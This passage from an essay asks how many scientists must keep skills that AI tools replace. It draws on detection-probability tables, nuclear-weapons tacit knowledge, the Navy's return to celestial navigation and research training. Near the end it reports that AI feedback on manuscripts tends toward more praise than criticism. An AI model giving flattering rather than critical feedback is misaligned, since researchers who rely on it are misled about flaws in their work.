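That seems too strong for many errors. The biologist can run a tool's code on an invented dataset whose right answer she knows, without being able to write the code. She can also know that she is out of her depth and whom to ask. But knowing a little is not always enough. Lin and Sohail (2026), in *Recalibrating academic expertise in the age of generative AI*, argue that every researcher needs three "meta-skills":

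- strategic direction, which means deciding what to give an AI system and how to ask for it
- critical discernment, which means spotting errors in the output
- systematic calibration, which means testing the output, correcting it and trying again if necessary

Lin and Sohail report evidence that AI systems make subtle but fundamental errors that non-experts consistently miss, and that people trust longer explanations more. They consider discernment particularly crucial where researchers lack expertise, but that must also be where it is hardest. Their meta-skills therefore add to knowledge of a subject and can't replace it.

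### How many people need each part of the skill

Much of the disagreement comes from treating fallback competence as one ability. It has three parts, and they call for different numbers of people.

| Part | What the person can do | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Suspect that a result is wrong, and know whom to ask | Everyone who relies on the tool for work that nobody else will check |
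| Repairing | Find the cause and correct it | A few specialists in each field, within reach of the people who notice |
| Replacing | Do the work without the tool | Someone on the spot if the work can't wait, and otherwise a few groups that can teach others |

The Pentium case fits this division. Nicely noticed the fault, a small group of specialists worked out how to avoid it, and everyone else could use their program. If each Pentium had made different mistakes, more people would have had to notice them. One person can find a fault that all copies of a tool share, but a mistake in a single analysis will probably go unnoticed unless someone working on that analysis catches it.

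### A thousand labs or ten testers

Suppose an AI tool has a fault that affects all its users, such as treating missing blood-pressure readings as zero. If *N* labs use the tool, and each has a chance *q* of noticing the fault in a given year, the chance that at least one of them notices is

1 − (1 − q)^N

This assumes that the labs notice independently. The figures are again invented.

| Labs | Chance that each notices in a year | Chance that at least one notices |
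|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary labs | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10 ordinary labs | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 labs that test the tool on purpose | 10% | 65% |

A thousand moderately alert labs would take about a year and a half on average to find the fault, and so would ten labs that look for faults. A field could therefore let most of its members lose the habit of checking, provided that it paid a few to test the tool properly. The dangerous case is the middle row, in which most people stop checking and nobody takes over, because the average wait would then be about 100 years.

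Labs with the same training may share blind spots. Suppose that half of all faults are of a kind no lab would recognize, and that each lab is twice as likely as before to notice the other half. Each lab's overall chance of noticing a fault is unchanged, but the thousand labs now find a fault 43% of the time and the ten testers 45%. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of Kitcher's model and later ones, attributes many of the benefits of dividing up research to differences among the researchers. Ten testers who learned different methods and use different tools would be a better choice than ten from one graduate program.

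Testers help much less with one-off mistakes. If each of the thousand labs makes a different mistake in its own analysis, and ten testers can each recheck five analyses a year, the testers will examine only 50 of the thousand. The labs would have to catch the mistakes in the other 950 themselves.

### Finding experts and believing them

Relying on specialists elsewhere works only if people can find them. Hardwig accepts that laypeople cannot rationally defer to experts they have no way to identify, but he thinks they can usually find someone better informed who will refer them to someone better still. That may become harder if everyone in a department can use AI to produce an analysis that looks competent, because the quality of a scientist's papers will no longer show whether they understand the method.

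People also have to believe the experts. Hardwig accepts that a layperson may reject an expert who seems biased or dishonest, and notes that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument itself. In the example above, if colleagues dismissed half of all correct warnings, the field's chance of learning of the fault within a year would fall from 63% to 39% with the thousand labs, and from 65% to 40% with the ten testers.

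Experts also need time, because a specialist who is too busy to look at a problem can't help the person who noticed it. The plant pathologist Mannaa, who edits and reviews for several journals, writes that reviewers face a growing workload with little recognition and are understandably tempted to use AI for their reports.

Finally, experts have to train successors. Suppose a tool that a thousand labs depend on becomes unavailable, and only ten people can do the work by hand. If everyone who has the skill can teach it to two others each year, the number of skilled people will triple annually and take five years to pass a thousand. A field might tolerate that delay for a specialized method, but not for something it uses every day. If the ten experts have retired, there may be nobody to teach the first students.

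### Weapons designers and tacit knowledge

Nuclear weapons design is a useful test because very few people have the skill. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that it depends on tacit knowledge, which people have but haven't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. They argue that if design stopped and nobody trained new designers, nuclear weapons would in an important sense become uninvented, and a country that wanted them again would have to repeat much of the work of inventing them.

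MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories for the study, which MacKenzie also includes in *Knowing Machines*. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they report that designers used programs of up to a million lines but insisted that they still needed human judgment. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling quickly as people retired.

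The history of copying the atomic bomb supports the same conclusion. In June 1945 a physicist at Los Alamos gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of an American bomb. The Soviet designers who set out to copy it had excellent physicists and Stalin's backing, but needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain's attempt to copy the bomb also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on that project.

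The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so these delays do not reflect tacit knowledge alone. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that later programs can learn from earlier ones how hard the task is, that people can acquire some of the skills in civilian nuclear power, and that a cruder design might be easier.

The case gives some support to both sides. A few dozen people kept an extremely difficult skill alive, so a skill can survive without being widespread. But written instructions could not replace them, and MacKenzie and Spinardi think the skill might be lost after a gap of about two generations. Statistics is much safer, because it has thousands of teachers and most of it is in textbooks. Skills such as recognizing that a cell culture looks unhealthy, or that a dataset looks too tidy, are at greater risk.

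Weapons designers also needed nuclear tests to find out whether their judgment was good, and many were uneasy about relying on simulations alone. Similarly, a group of scientists that keeps a skill in reserve should regularly try it on problems whose answers the group can check, or they may not realize that the skill has faded.

### Why the US Navy went back to the stars

The US Navy stopped teaching its officers celestial navigation, which uses the stars to work out a ship's position, and later decided it needed the skill. According to Arneson's Navy article *Charting a New Course* (2015), the Navy's university officer-training program dropped it in 2000 and the Naval Academy did so in 2006. (Defense One's *US Navy Revives Ancient Navigation as Cyber Threats Grow* (2015) dates the Academy's decision to the late 1990s.) Dropping it was sensible, because GPS was far more accurate and officers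 had limited training time in which to learn a complex electronic navigation system, as NPR's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* reports.

The Navy changed its mind for two reasons. First, an enemy might jam or hack GPS or shoot down its satellites, and officers would then need another way to navigate. Second, the head of Navy training wanted officers to understand the fundamentals, and compared an officer without them to a driver who blindly follows a car's navigation system. Such an officer might not notice when GPS is wrong.

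The Navy did not train everyone in celestial navigation to the same level. Yachting's *U.S. Navy celestial navigation* reports that the Navy restored the training for ships' navigators in 2011 and later planned to extend it to enlisted ranks. The Naval Academy resumed teaching the subject in 2015, with three classroom hours on the basic principles. Nearly 600 midshipmen also got some practice on summer cruises. The instructor NPR interviewed did not expect three hours of class to produce experts.

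The Navy could restart training in celestial navigation fairly easily because the skill had survived elsewhere. According to Boing Boing (2015), the Naval Academy turned for help to the Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it. Textbooks had survived too. This supports the view that a skill need exist only in some places, as long as one of them still teaches it. It also helped that the Navy acted before any war had cut off its GPS. A ship whose satellite navigation fails in mid-ocean needs someone on board who already has the skill, whereas most laboratories can wait for someone to learn it.

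The revived skill is also much less accurate than GPS. Boing Boing puts its accuracy at about 1.5 miles, which is good enough to bring a ship close to its destination. Similarly, scientists working without an AI tool don't need to match its performance. They need to be good enough to keep essential work going and to notice when the tool is badly wrong.

### How junior work produces experts

Even if science needs only a few experts, it has to produce them. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were still relying on skills their operators had developed when they ran the plants by hand, and several recent writers have a similar worry about research.

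*The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, accepts Autor's argument that the judgment of senior scientists, clinicians and judges will remain essential when AI does routine knowledge work. But it warns that people acquired this judgment by doing the routine work, through "productive struggle" with methods and data. An institution that automates junior tasks may therefore have nobody to succeed its present experts when they leave.

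Lin and Sohail describe how this could happen in a laboratory. Researchers have traditionally become competent by reviewing literature, writing code and designing studies. A student who delegates these tasks may develop "pseudo-competence", feeling methodologically sophisticated because the designs sound plausible but unable to see a basic flaw in them. Observers have watched programming students repeatedly submit incorrect AI-generated code and ask the AI to fix it, without working out what was wrong. Times Higher Education raises the same issue about pipetting and microscope work, which taught students more than the mechanical steps.

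Even if only some scientists need a skill in mid-career, many may have to start learning it, because nobody knows in advance who will become the experts. Suppose a field needs 300 specialists in detecting flawed analyses, and each works for 30 years. It has to replace 10 a year. If one student in 20 has the talent and interest, 200 students a year must do enough of the work to find out who does. The other 190 can then forget most of what they learned.

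*The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia* (2026) argues that academia exists to advance knowledge for humans and to educate young minds, so an uncritical rush to automate intellectual work would undermine its purpose. This objection would hold even if the tools never failed. Because it concerns the purpose of universities, a defender of the calculator objection could accept it and still deny that science would become less accurate.

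Mannaa's supervisor drew figures and calculated standard deviations by hand. Mannaa used software for both as a student, and he thinks it replaced manual effort, whereas AI replaces thinking. A reader objected that slide rules and calculators also replaced cognitive effort, in multiplication, and that people came to rely on them after many successful uses. The reader is right about multiplication, but Mannaa's argument is stronger if he compares what the lost effort taught. Drawing a graph by hand probably taught his supervisor a little about the data, while deciding what a set of results means is most of what a scientist has to learn.

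So far, the evidence that automating junior work produces worse experts is indirect. Shen and Tamkin's experiment with programmers, for instance, covered only a short session. No scientist has yet gone from first-year student to senior professor with today's tools.

### Practice, reserved tasks and AI tutors

Defenders of offloading can reply that junior tasks were never an efficient way to train people. A student might spend months cleaning data and meet one serious flaw. Deliberate practice, meaning exercises that target a particular weakness and give prompt feedback, could be quicker. A teacher could plant errors in ten AI-written analyses and ask students to find them in an afternoon. This would train students directly to notice errors, and the teacher could measure how well they do it. But the teacher can plant only errors that somebody has thought of, and students who know that every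 analysis contains one will look harder than they would at work.

Another approach is to reserve some tasks for people. Mannaa advises trainees to write the first version of a paper themselves and use AI only to polish it. He also wants humans to keep doing peer review. He says that anyone who can't explain a paper's central argument without looking at the AI output does not own the work. These rules are simple, and they let people practice on real research. But a supervisor can't easily tell whether a student has followed them, and Mannaa admits that people will depend more on AI if universities reward speed and volume.

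The most promising reply is that AI could teach the skills it might otherwise displace. Lin and Sohail point out that researchers can study AI-written examples and get detailed comments immediately instead of waiting weeks. They warn that without careful prompting the feedback tends to contain more praise than criticism, so they suggest asking the model to act as a hostile reviewer and list every threat to a study's validity.

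AI tutoring should also be compared with the supervision students actually get. *In which generative AI interferes with scientific training* (Occam's Typewriter, 2026) describes Bastien Le Guellec, an early-career clinician-scientist whose supervisor used to tear his drafts apart. Refining a manuscript took many rounds, so he turned to ChatGPT. Hong and Drew (2026), in *Who Do You Trust More*, say that researchers often get little mentorship, and that the feedback they do get may be late or influenced by politics. An AI system is patient and always available. Hong and Drew worry that young scientists may therefore avoid the harsh criticism from colleagues on which good research depends.

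Whether an AI tutor helps will depend on how it works. In Bastani and colleagues' school experiment, a chatbot that gave hints neither harmed nor improved pupils' learning. This result is encouraging for preventing skill loss, but it doesn't show that AI can train better experts than people do.

### What institutions have tried

The Navy's chief made celestial navigation a requirement for officers. Nobody has that authority in science, so universities, journals and funders decide separately, and they have mostly offered advice. *Expertise Before Augmentation* (2026) describes the work of Arjun Krishnan, who co-directs PhD training programs at the University of Colorado Anschutz. He argues that AI can undermine expertise if students start using it too early, and has published a set of principles and a guide to putting them into practice. The guide is optional for supervisors, unlike the rules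 that require pilots and reactor operators to keep practicing to stay qualified.

Journals have focused on disclosure. Mannaa cites recommendations from the World Association of Medical Editors that authors say how they used chatbots and not list them as authors. Readers can learn from these disclosures that AI helped with a paper, but not whether anyone on the team could have found its mistakes.

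Governments have put more effort into AI adoption. Hong and Drew complain that programs such as the Genesis Mission in the United States and South Korea's AI Co-Scientist Challenge neglect the risks to how scientists think and work together. They recommend teaching young scientists about dependence on AI and testing whether models discourage it.
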